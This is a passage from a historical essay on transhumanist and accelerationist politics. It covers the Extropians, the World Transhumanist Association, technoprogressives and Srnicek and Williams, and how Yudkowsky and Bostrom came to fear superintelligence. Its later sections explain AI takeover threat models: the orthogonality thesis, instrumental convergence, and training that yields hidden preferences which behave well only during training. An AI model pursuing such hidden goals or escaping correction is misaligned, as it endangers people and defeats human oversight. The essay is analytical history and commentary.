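Hughes dates version 3.0 to 2000, but the list archive shows that More posted a nearly final text on 21 October 1998 and gave readers until the end of the month to comment. Hughes presents the revision partly as a response to the World Transhumanist Association, whose less libertarian founding documents appeared in draft only in 1999, too late for More to have been responding to the published drafts. He did contribute to those documents, and work on them began in 1998, so the two groups may well have influenced each other. The messages, however, show him changing his mind in discussion with his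 own list.

### Were they libertarians?

Most of his readers do not seem to have followed him. In the poll of February and March 2002, 56% of respondents chose libertarian or anarchist labels and 15% mostly favored a minimal state. More than 80% of all respondents were male, and over half were under thirty.

People with strong political opinions may have been more likely to answer. The 56% also includes both people who wanted no state and libertarians who wanted a small one. A single poll cannot show whether opinion on the list had shifted since 1998. The poll is still good evidence that libertarians were common among active members, and it agrees with what observers reported. Goertzel, writing in 2000, thought the vast majority were radical libertarians.

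The leaders disliked the description. More had already rejected it. Natasha Vita-More, an artist married to More who later became the institute's president, objected when Hughes posted an abstract tracing transhumanism to white, affluent, male American internet culture and its militant libertarianism. "This sentence is incorrect, James," she wrote in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). Her counterexamples were FM-2030, whose politics was "Globalism"; Timothy Leary, a "Radical Democrat"; herself, formerly a Green and a Democrat; and More, who was British, "not affluent", and had supported Friends of the Earth and the peace movement as well as libertarianism.

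Vita-More had a point about transhumanism's origins, since Leary and FM-2030 helped prepare the way for it and neither fits Hughes's description of its politics. But her examples are founders and forerunners, so they are weak evidence about the people who joined the list in the 1990s. Those people had found a magazine that discussed private law, private money and ocean colonies. When the institute closed, the libertarian magazine Reason made the same distinction, noting in *Extropy Institute Closes* that the institute had no official political philosophy but many supporters "with a distinctly libertarian bent".

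### Bill Joy and the Progress Action Coalition

In April 2000 Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might be able to make them. He proposed that humanity relinquish the most dangerous lines of research. His argument was harder for Extropians to dismiss than a protest from Greenpeace, because Joy was a leading computer engineer and took their predictions seriously.

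Others shared Joy's concerns. The Turning Point Project campaigned against genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. That August, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then eager to build superintelligence, told the list that it seemed to be the first campaign "aimed specifically at the Singularity" (Yudkowsky 2000, *Re: Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again*).

The Extropians organised their response at their fifth conference, in June 2001, where Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act. *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* (Angelica, 2001) reports that Robert Bradbury, speaking from the audience, said opponents of these technologies had the blood of billions on their hands, and asked them, "what if you're wrong?" The audience applauded. Bradbury's argument that delaying medical research leads to deaths is a serious objection to relinquishment. But Joy could have asked him the same question,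 because if Bradbury was wrong the technologies might kill everyone, which is worse than the delay in cures that Joy's error would cause.

The leaders disagreed about tactics. Burch thought direct conflict was unavoidable because the limits their opponents wanted were "fundamentally incompatible" with individual autonomy. Vita-More told Angelica that many of the opponents' concerns were "valid to a degree" and that she wanted open debate. Before the conference, she had spoken with people at Greenpeace and the Green Party.

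Hughes called Pro-Act a political action committee, the American term for a group that raises money for elections. Vita-More's founding statement, *ANNOUNCE: Progress Action Coalition* (2001), describes it more mildly as a "conduit of information and exchange" for people countering bias against advanced technology. Its first project was a moderated email forum. The next day, a list member asked what the plan was, having found little more than a one-page website without links (Atkins 2001, *Re: ARTICLE*). In March 2002 Hughes wrote that the group was "still being established". After that it seems to have faded away without running a campaign, and the institute did not mention it in its 2006 list of achievements.

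That list did include a later effort, the Vital Progress Summit, which the institute announced in February 2004 to oppose a report from President Bush's bioethics council. The institute also planned to issue a "ProActionary Statement" against the precautionary principle (Extropy Institute 2004, *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release*). "I have a right to make my own choice about my future health," Vita-More said in the press release. She was making the 1991 argument in a form that people with no interest in abolishing the state could accept.

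### Closing the institute

On 3 May 2006 Vita-More told members that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute because it considered the institute's mission "essentially completed" (Vita-More 2006, *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*). The website would become a library. A former board member wrote for the Lifeboat Foundation that the institute also closed because it had little financial support and was too far ahead of its time.

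The claim of success is fair if the mission was to develop and spread a philosophy, as the letter defined it. By then, many countries had transhumanist groups. The political programme of 1991 had achieved much less. Drugs still needed FDA approval, and no one had settled Extropia. The letter directed members to the proactionary principle, More's rule that people should be free to innovate unless someone can justify a restriction. Governments could use this rule, whereas fifteen years earlier the Extropians had argued that self-transformation should be free of government control.

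## Acceleration under public control: technoprogressives and left accelerationists

Many people on the Extropians' email list wanted longer lives and better minds but had no wish to abolish the state. In 1997 or 1998, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce started the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which gave these people an organisation of their own. Some of its members later made a left-wing case for acceleration, arguing that technology can free people from work, illness and want, but only if the public helps pay for it, regulates it for safety and opens it to everyone. In 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, two academics in Britain, made a more radical version of this case, starting from Marx's ideas.

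The WTA's Transhumanist Declaration described both needless prohibition and the extinction of intelligent life as tragedies. Anyone who agreed needed a way to tell needless prohibitions from necessary ones. The next clause called for forums for rational debate and "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". Hughes saw this as a break with the Extropians, who mostly trusted the market to deal with any danger. But the Declaration did not specify who would make the decisions, and its last clause ruled out support for any party or platform.

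The association's list of frequently asked questions, drafted in 1999, was almost as cautious about inequality. It conceded that only the rich might be able to afford the first drugs or implants that raised intelligence, but argued that banning them for that reason would be misguided. It said that a society that found the inequality unacceptable could tax the rich and offer enhancements through social security, but did not recommend this.

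In 2000 Hughes revealed that a site in a ring of linked transhumanist websites was full of neo-Nazi propaganda. The ring's members could not agree on whether to expel the site, and the owner dissolved the ring instead. In early 2002 the WTA set a limit to its political neutrality, voting that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism.

### Hughes's third axis

James Hughes, a sociologist and a member of the Democratic Socialists of America since the early 1980s, wanted transhumanists to go further and take up social democracy. *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) argued that people in the twentieth century disagreed along two axes, an economic one (taxes, unions and welfare) and a cultural one (religion, nation, race and sex). It argued that biotechnology was adding a third, "biopolitics", with transhumanists at one end and "bio-Luddites", who reject things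 like designer babies and greatly extended lives, at the other. FM-2030 had wanted "up" to replace left and right, but Hughes expected the new axis to add to the old ones, so transhumanists would still have to take a side on taxes and welfare.

One of Hughes's examples was a petition on embryo cloning that the activist Jeremy Rifkin circulated. More than a hundred bioethicists and progressive activists signed it, which put them on the same side as the Christian right. But Hughes also reports that many of them did not know they had endorsed a bill to criminalize some medical research. That makes the alliance look more like a misunderstanding than a new political division.

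The left was one of two audiences Hughes had to persuade. He argued that if it rejected biotechnology because capitalism had produced it, it would have to reject every other technology too. In his view, technologies create new conflicts over power but do not decide who wins them. Some might even reduce inequality. If every parent had access to genetic choice, for example, all children could start life with similar abilities.

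Hughes's strongest argument to libertarians concerned catastrophe. Bell had based his system of private law on insurance, and Hughes asked, "What insurance policy covers accidental destruction of the biosphere?" He thought only governments could take precautions on that scale. He also argued that regulation protects technologies from bans, because frightened voters will support prohibition if they see no other way to be safe. He thought national health insurance should cover enhancements so that the public would not see them as a privilege of the rich and want them banned. He expected AI and nanotechnology to make work scarce, and thought that without a guaranteed income and a shorter working week, the unemployed might go back to smashing machines. Most of these arguments appeal to a libertarian's wish to have the technology rather than to a belief in equality, which was sensible for his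 audience.

Hughes was less convincing about Hayek. He wrote that transhumanists want to replace chance with design, so it is inconsistent of them to praise the market for being undesigned. But More had denied only that anyone could design a whole society, and it is consistent to think that people can redesign themselves but not an economy. Hughes was more convincing when he said that markets also depend on laws, courts and police, although Bell would have answered that people can buy those services too.

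Hughes differed sharply from the Extropians on who may stop a technology. "Human enhancements must be proven safe before being used," he wrote, although he did not want regulators to give in to vague fears. But by his own account, many social democrats were hostile to biotechnology, so the strong social democratic state he wanted might have employed many regulators inclined to refuse approval. He needed the left to change its mind about technology before he could safely give it the power to regulate.

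Hughes and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in the mid-2000s, and its supporters came to prefer the word "technoprogressive" to "democratic transhumanist". In *What is a Technoprogressive?*, Treder (2009) borrowed a definition from Wikipedia, under which technology can be "profoundly empowering and emancipatory" when accountable democratic authorities make sure that people share its costs, risks and benefits fairly.

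### What the members called themselves

By January 2006 some critics were calling the WTA a socialist organisation. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, answered them on the Extropians' list with the results of two surveys of WTA members. The table sums the figures within each of his groups. The columns do not total exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Group | Labels in the group | 2003 | 2005 |
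|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Libertarian, European liberal, anarcho-capitalist, Randian/Objectivist, minarchist | 23% | 22% |
| Socialist | Libertarian socialist, democratic socialist, left anarchist, communist | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive | Progressive, Green, social democrat, US-style liberal, radical | 21% | 21% |
| Moderate | Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Conservative | Christian Democrat, conservative, far right | 4% | 2% |
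| Upwinger | Upwinger or advocate of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | Not political | 15% | 12% |

The figures are adequate evidence against the charge. The left made up less than 40% of the members, even counting socialists and progressives together. The libertarian share depends on which labels count as libertarian, and excluding the "European liberals" lowers it to 17% and 15%. About a tenth of the members still chose FM-2030's label decades after he coined it.

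Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, concluded from two results of a third survey that most members foresaw serious conflict. Almost a third of respondents thought that new technologies would cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic" change in societies worldwide by 2040. Only 46% believed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society, though some of the rest may have been unsure.

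Later surveys covered IEET's readers. More than 400 people answered in 2013, and each could pick several labels. IEET reported that 48% chose "technoprogressive". Of these, 69% also chose a liberal or social democratic label, 26% chose "upwinger", 14% chose a libertarian label, and 91% were male. Hughes (2017), in *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, reported that the technoprogressive share had risen to 54%, but he gave no sample size and put the 2013 figure at 46% instead of 48%. The share of technoprogressives who also called themselves democratic socialists rose from 15% to 25%.

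The surveys cannot show that transhumanists moved left from the libertarian majority in the 2002 poll of the Extropian list, because they covered different people. The 2002 poll covered users of that list, the WTA surveyed its own members, and IEET surveyed readers of a site that promotes technoprogressive ideas. Some people had avoided the Extropians because of the group's politics, so the WTA would have looked more left-wing even if nobody had changed their mind. The questions also differed. The 2002 results put all anarchists under one label, while the WTA separated left anarchists from anarcho-capitalists, and IEET let people choose as many labels as they liked. The small changes between the WTA's own surveys may also be due to chance, since Hughes's message does not give the number of members who answered.

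### How the left lost the association

The WTA renamed itself Humanity+ around the start of 2009. Hughes later wrote that libertarians and believers in the Singularity campaigned that year to take over its board. By his account, they pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, the leader of the seasteading movement, and the investor Peter Thiel's philanthropy helped them dominate transhumanism afterwards. In Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism*, a 2026 interview he conducted, Hughes recalled that people began talking about seasteading when Thiel's money started to arrive.

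Notices from the time describe a more gradual change. Friedman did win a seat in January 2009, but only for a year. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists four people from IEET's circle among the other seven winners: George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Mike LaTorra and Mike Treder. A year later, IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were "stepping down", while LaTorra stayed and Goertzel became chair. Cannon (2010), in *MTA Affiliation and Unaffiliation with Humanity+*, wrote that Bostrom and Hughes "chose not to continue". Hughes had already resigned as executive director in 2006 to spend more time on IEET, according to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006).

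Dvorsky may still have been pressured to leave. People who are forced out often say they are stepping down, and he left halfway through a two-year term. The new board soon ended its affiliation with IEET. But it also ended all its others, including the one with the Singularity Institute, which would be odd for a board of Singularity enthusiasts. Cannon suspected that the directors mainly wanted to get rid of the Mormon transhumanists without appearing anti-religious.

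Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longer lives, came closest to a reply from the other side. During the election, its post *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009) complained that the association gave a lot of thought to "policy, government, control" and little to progress. A later post, *Humanity+ Board Elections Open*, welcomed a "very different" board, so the site agreed with Hughes that the organisation had changed. The left certainly lost its hold on the board, but "takeover" probably overstates what happened, since the left's leaders had been moving their efforts to IEET for years.

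### Taking over what capitalism built

Hughes wanted to regulate capitalism and share out what it produced, while Srnicek and Williams wanted to replace it, partly because they thought it had become too slow. Their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS* addressed a left that was struggling to respond to the 2008 financial crisis and, in their view, wasted its energy on marches, assemblies and local projects. They called this "folk politics".

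Srnicek and Williams accepted Marx's view that competition between firms had driven technology forward. But by 2013, they argued, firms were fighting over patents, monopolising ideas and selling "marginally better consumer gadgetry". The economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that the working day would fall to three hours, but automation had not shortened it that far. Srnicek and Williams concluded that the left should keep the factories, logistics networks and computer platforms that capitalism had built and use them for common ends. They also disagreed with Nick Land, a philosopher who expected capitalism to leave humanity behind. Land, they wrote, "confuses speed with acceleration", because capitalism moves fast but only within limits that never change.

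The new economy would need planning. Srnicek and Williams admired Project Cybersyn, a Chilean experiment that combined computers with economic modelling, and similar Soviet work in the 1950s and 1960s. They blamed both failures on the politics and technology of the time, and expected network analysis and large data sets to make a complex economy easier to understand. This only partly answers Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. Phones and online shops now record much of what people want without asking them, so planners would have more information than Hayek supposed, but someone would still have to decide what the economy is for.

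The manifesto is vague about who that would be. It calls for a "collectively controlled legitimate vertical authority" and defines democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", instead of by voting or discussion. It does not explain how people could remove planners who misjudged the goal, or who could stop a dangerous technology. Hughes at least proposed an elected government with a safety regulator.

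Srnicek and Williams considered climate breakdown the most critical danger, and they also feared that water and energy would run out. Unlike the MIT team, which had wanted limits on growth, they wanted "maximal mastery" over society and its environment. They also hoped to revive the dreams of leaving the Earth and changing the human body, and argued that only a post-capitalist society could keep the promises of the space programmes. These hopes resemble FM-2030's, but he expected automation to leave people with nothing to quarrel over, whereas they wrote, "Never believe that technology will be sufficient to save us." They wanted better technology because they thought the left would need it to win its conflicts.

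### Full automation and basic income

Their book *Inventing the Future* (2015) turned the manifesto into four demands, which *Technological utopias nuts and bolts* (2016) quotes: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. The demands support one another. People with a basic income can refuse bad jobs, so employers must either pay more or buy machines. The shorter week shares out the remaining work, and a weaker work ethic makes it respectable to do less of it. AI matters in this plan because it replaces labour, and the plan does not require AI to be superhuman.

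In an online discussion of the book that year, Lewis and Bell (2015), in *(Why We Can't) Let the Machines Do It*, objected more to its picture of the future than to its policies. They disliked its single story of progress for everybody, but thought a basic income might be useful because it would free people to pursue many different lives. They also thought the book's attack on "folk politics" drew too neat a contrast between resistance and action. Other critics complained that the book seemed to treat ecology as little more than a fringe benefit of automation.

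In their reply, *Reinventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams (2015) sought to correct some misunderstandings and acknowledge the book's limitations, calling it "a contribution to a larger debate". Horgan (2021) similarly reads the book as a provocation as much as a prediction. This reading makes full automation easier to defend, since people can push towards it without expecting to achieve it. But much of the work that would remain is caring for children, the sick and the old, which many people would not want to hand over to machines. A basic income alone does not determine who should do this work.

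In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Benanav argued that jobs were scarce because economic growth had slowed, not because machines were replacing workers unusually fast. He also argued that a basic income would leave the same people in control of investment. He wrote before the current generation of AI, which may yet cause the unemployment he doubted, but his point about control of investment would still hold if it did.

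Srnicek supported basic income because he thought it would give workers power. In the interview *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left* (2018), he said that his book had come out during a wave of interest in the idea, when governments were already considering it. The debate had lacked a Marxist argument, and some right-wing supporters wanted a basic income to replace the welfare state. But it would strengthen workers only if it were high enough to live on without a job, which would cost a great deal in taxes.

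### Both currents in 2025 and 2026

Private companies have since built the most powerful AI systems, which weakens the manifesto's complaint that capitalism produces only better gadgets. But the manifesto also made the weaker claim that capitalism directs technology "towards needlessly narrow ends", and Srnicek has moved closer to this view. According to his publisher's summary, *Nick Srnicek, Silicon Empires* (2025), AI "looks set to consolidate the power and position of Big Tech". In The Blockchain Socialist's podcast interview *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, he discusses why new AI companies still depend on the infrastructure of established ones. Jacobin's review of the book, *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), adds that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024 and had changed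 course within a year. The infrastructure that the manifesto proposed to put to common use has become more valuable, and its owners now have the state as a powerful customer.

The technoprogressives still have an organisation. IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, which Hughes wrote after the 2024 US election, calls for universal healthcare, a small but growing basic income and public money for research on ageing. It also borrows the abundance movement's complaint that regulation stops governments from building things. Hughes wanted quicker approval of medicines but stricter rules for AI. He considered the European Union's AI regulations a good start, and proposed experimenting with publicly owning the most powerful models or running them as public utilities. Srnicek and Williams had wanted to do something similar with capitalism's platforms. IEET (2026) advertised a talk by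 Hughes in favour of "universal basic compute", which would give everyone access to AI.

In 2026 the technoprogressives were at odds with much of the left over AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a bill to restrict the building of AI data centres. The April episode notes of the Technoprogressive Hub, IEET's podcast, called opposition to AI "Luddite, not technoprogressive", but added that technoprogressives might have to accept some of it to win the left's support for safety rules. In the *Left Transhumanism* interview, Hughes told Luis Arroyo, vice chairman of the New York Transhumanist Party, that he wanted AI regulated but was uncomfortable with opposing data centres wholesale. Arroyo thought the left's complaint that billionaires were building AI for themselves was legitimate, but that the left was rejecting the technology along with its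 ownership. He suggested that the left might think differently about data centres that met environmental standards, compensated their neighbours and shared their benefits with the public, but admitted that nobody had such a model yet.

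## How some advocates of superintelligence came to fear it

Hughes, a social democrat who already trusted governments in many other areas, wanted them to guard against technological disasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky ended up asking governments for far more, although he began as an individualist who wanted superintelligence, a mind much more capable than any human's, built as soon as possible. He joined the Extropians' email list as a teenager. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, one of the earliest organisations in what became the AI safety camp, the people and groups that want to constrain AI development mainly because of catastrophic risk.

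### As fast as possible

Yudkowsky was seventeen in November 1996, when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list. In the announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he promised to explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile, and offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Vernor Vinge, who had given him the idea, was less cheerful, and had predicted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that the human era would end soon after machines surpassed people.

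*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thought it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence "and who works to that end". Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because about 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might end that. He also argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that only the superintelligence could have a conscience. He thought delay would require coercion, which would drive the research into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

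Yudkowsky asked Singularitarians not to suppress any technology, even one they dreaded. He expected nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule, to lead to a very short planet-wide war. Yet he opposed regulating it, because he thought a Congress that regulated nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI. He also distrusted his own judgement, since AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply. He was willing to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons, but thought that "to suppress their development is suicide". He traced these attitudes to the movement's origins, writing that it "grew out of transhumanist anarchocapitalism".

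*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed reaching the Singularity by starting an AI industry around open-source software. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the message announcing the plan, gave 2010 as the target date. The Singularity Institute, founded in July 2000, dropped the open-source method but still aimed to reach the Singularity quickly.

### The nanotechnology debate

Yudkowsky lost confidence in technology in general before he lost confidence in AI. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that in 1997 or 1998 some of his fellow technophiles argued that people could easily defend themselves against hostile nanomachines, for instance behind walls of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. He added that people could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe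 and control every one and zero. During this argument, he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at risk.

He decided that nanotechnology might kill everyone, so someone had to build a superintelligence before that happened. He did not become more cautious about AI, and he admitted in 2008 that he had kept his old plan and changed only his reason for it.

Hughes thought that belief in the Singularity helped explain why most Extropians dismissed catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky replied on the list in January 2002 that he thought he could "legitimately lay claim to having had the most worried outlook" in the debate on "goo prophylaxis", which meant preventing runaway self-replicating nanomachines. This was probably the debate he described in 2008. He was defending himself, but in front of people who had witnessed the debate and could contradict him.

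Yudkowsky was only one member, so his worry does not refute a generalisation about the others, and by his own account his opponents had thought the problem easy. But his example counts against Hughes's explanation, because he was both one of the Singularity's keenest advocates and one of the people most afraid of nanotechnology. In the late 1990s his belief in the Singularity made him complacent about AI, not about nanotechnology.

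Yudkowsky also complained that Hughes had confused two groups. He wrote that the Singularity's advocates were "an entirely separate subsector of transhumanism" that included progressives such as Goertzel. That may have been true of the members, but Yudkowsky had named Extropianism in the *Principles* as part of the movement's intellectual heritage.

### A clever mind can want anything

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence of any kind as soon as possible, because he thought it would work out what was right and do it. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reconstructs his 1997 argument.

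1. Either life has a meaning or it does not.
2. If it does not, no choice is better than any other, so anyone making plans can ignore this possibility.
3. If it does, humans have spent 2,500 years failing to agree on what the meaning is, so they need a superintelligence to find it.
4. A superintelligence that discovers what is right will act on it.

The last step was his assumption, which he hadn't thought to state, that any mind that reaches a conclusion about what is right must be motivated to act on it.

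In September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he was still sure superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this "precludes taking us apart for spare atoms". He wrote that his commitment to the Singularity stayed about the same whether he put the chances of such outcomes at 0% or 90%. So he already accepted that AI might kill everyone, but not yet that it might do so for no good reason.

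Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, presumably had this preference, and Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins an honest deal. He therefore began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality in case it did not find one for itself. He called this problem Friendly AI and at first treated it as a precaution.

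He changed his mind more thoroughly while writing a science-fiction story. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the story's plot device, a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any mind planning it. Yudkowsky had been thinking of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. With this third example, he saw that all three steer the future into a small region of what is possible, and that the power to steer does not determine which region.

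The machine in this argument has a model that predicts the result of each action it could take, and a ranking of the possible results. More intelligence gives it better predictions, so it gets more of what it ranks highly, but the ranking stays the same. A machine that ranks futures by the number of paperclips in them could understand human ethics perfectly and still have no reason to act ethically. When Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have killed humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools with no purpose to serve, including "computers without programs to run".

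Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He warns elsewhere that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years, and one reader who remembered the period thought most of it had happened about a year earlier. He concluded that he should have stopped and admitted that he did not know how to build such a machine safely.

Philosophers now call the claim that intelligence and goals are independent the "orthogonality thesis". Yudkowsky pairs it with instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to do harm, because people and the things they need are made of atoms that the machines could use. Caplan (2016), an economist who disputes Yudkowsky's conclusions, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

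A person can accept orthogonality and still not expect a disaster, because it means only that a very capable machine could have terrible goals. Someone who thinks such a machine probably will have terrible goals must also believe that developers will fail to give it decent ones and that nobody will be able to correct it afterwards. In 2008 a reader called Roko objected that Yudkowsky was treating every mind as a machine that maximises one measure of success, when this might be only one sort of mind, and an unwise sort to build. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not like that, but he did not think this weakened his point. Today's language models learn from human writing and so contain a great deal of information about what people value. If Yudkowsky is right, that alone should not reassure anyone, because a system can have this information without having those values as its goals.

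### Bostrom and the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom, the co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, brought the various dangers together in one framework in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly die out. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. His example of the last was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion.

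Bostrom, who had not joined the opponents of technology, also counted a permanent end to progress as an existential risk. For instance, a religious or ecological movement might take over the world and use advanced surveillance to stop technology from advancing. He considered such outcomes much less likely than extinction.

Bostrom disagreed with the Extropians about how to avoid these disasters. Max More had argued that people learn what works when many of them are free to experiment. Bostrom pointed out that humanity cannot learn from a mistake that nobody survives. He also thought markets would provide too little protection against extinction, since everyone benefits from that protection whether or not they pay for it.

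Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently ban a technology with large commercial value. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so he proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, he thought a destructive self-replicating nanotechnology machine would be easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so the world would probably go through a period without a defence against an existing weapon. Governments could shorten that period by funding the defence early, delaying the weapon, or both.

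Yudkowsky had also wanted technologies to arrive in a particular order, with AI before nanotechnology, but he was prepared to pursue this only by speeding up AI. Bostrom was willing to hold technologies back, by force if necessary. He wrote that respect for national sovereignty was no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. In his view, countries should seek agreement first, but a powerful state or coalition might have to act alone and pre-emptively.

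Bostrom shared the Extropians' hope for a posthuman future, but his position was very different from the Extropian politics of 1991. More had wanted to abolish the FDA, and Bell had asked whether law needed a state at all. Bostrom would let governments stop a technology outside their own borders to protect that future.

His own paper shows two difficulties with his proposal. A world authority with enough surveillance to enforce such decisions might also be able to end progress for good, which was one of the disasters on his list. It is also hard to know in advance which research is dangerous. Bostrom gives the example of Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and then published the work. Someone reviewing the project beforehand might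 well have called it safe. This is a milder version of Hayek's problem, because slowing down a handful of technologies takes much less knowledge than running an economy.

### From building it safely to forbidding it

Yudkowsky came to fear superintelligence, but for many years his remedy was to build a safe one himself rather than turn to governments.

In 2008, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded the company DeepMind two years later, criticized Yudkowsky's plan in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg argued that making AI friendly would take longer than making it powerful, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. He also thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important problems. Yudkowsky replied that safety could not be added to an AI as a separate part, because it affected the whole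 design, and that researchers had to forget their rivals and the clock to see the problem properly. This did not really answer Legg's point about speed. If Legg was right, Yudkowsky's plan could succeed only if somebody slowed the other groups down.

The institute did consider a treaty restricting AI, but in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues thought that one would be hard to enforce and preferred to build a friendly AI. Yudkowsky still held this view in 2013, when the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him as saying that civilisation by itself was not dealing with AI friendliness, "so our mission: just go do it".

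Ten years later other companies were far ahead and the problem was still unsolved. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, and Elon Musk, who had founded his own AI company that month. They asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but the leading laboratories carried on.

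Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for Time, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to track the chips and, as a last resort, to be willing to destroy an illicit data centre by airstrike. He had called suppression suicide in 2000, but he now thought it was the only way to survive. His position was now close to the one Bostrom had held in 2002, except that Bostrom had not singled out AI.

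Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the full argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares think this training produces strange preferences that happen to lead to good behaviour during training but may not afterwards. They argue that a superintelligence would then use the world's resources to satisfy its preferences, and people would die as a side effect. They want an international treaty to stop the race to build superintelligence and to put large collections of AI chips under supervision.

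This gives a reason to expect developers to fail, which the orthogonality thesis does not. Critics dispute this step most, since preferences that are hard to inspect need not be lethal. Some also point to Yudkowsky's record. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel gave examples of Yudkowsky's overconfident predictions as a reason not to defer to him too much, though Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly. Yudkowsky's failed target date of 2010 is a good reason to distrust his forecasts, but it matters less to the argument about goals, which does not depend on a date.

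The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry. Few of these people had any connection with transhumanism. Their expectation that researchers satisfy scientists and the public before starting reversed the Extropians' view that governments should have to justify interfering with research.

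Some people who share these fears build AI anyway. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That month Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, but two years later he opposed requiring government approval before release. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, supported a 2025 California law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. Such companies want the government to supervise AI development, while Yudkowsky wants the government to stop it. Outsiders often suspect the companies of seeking rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. People concerned about safety now also help fund election campaigns.

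### Did the warnings speed up the race?

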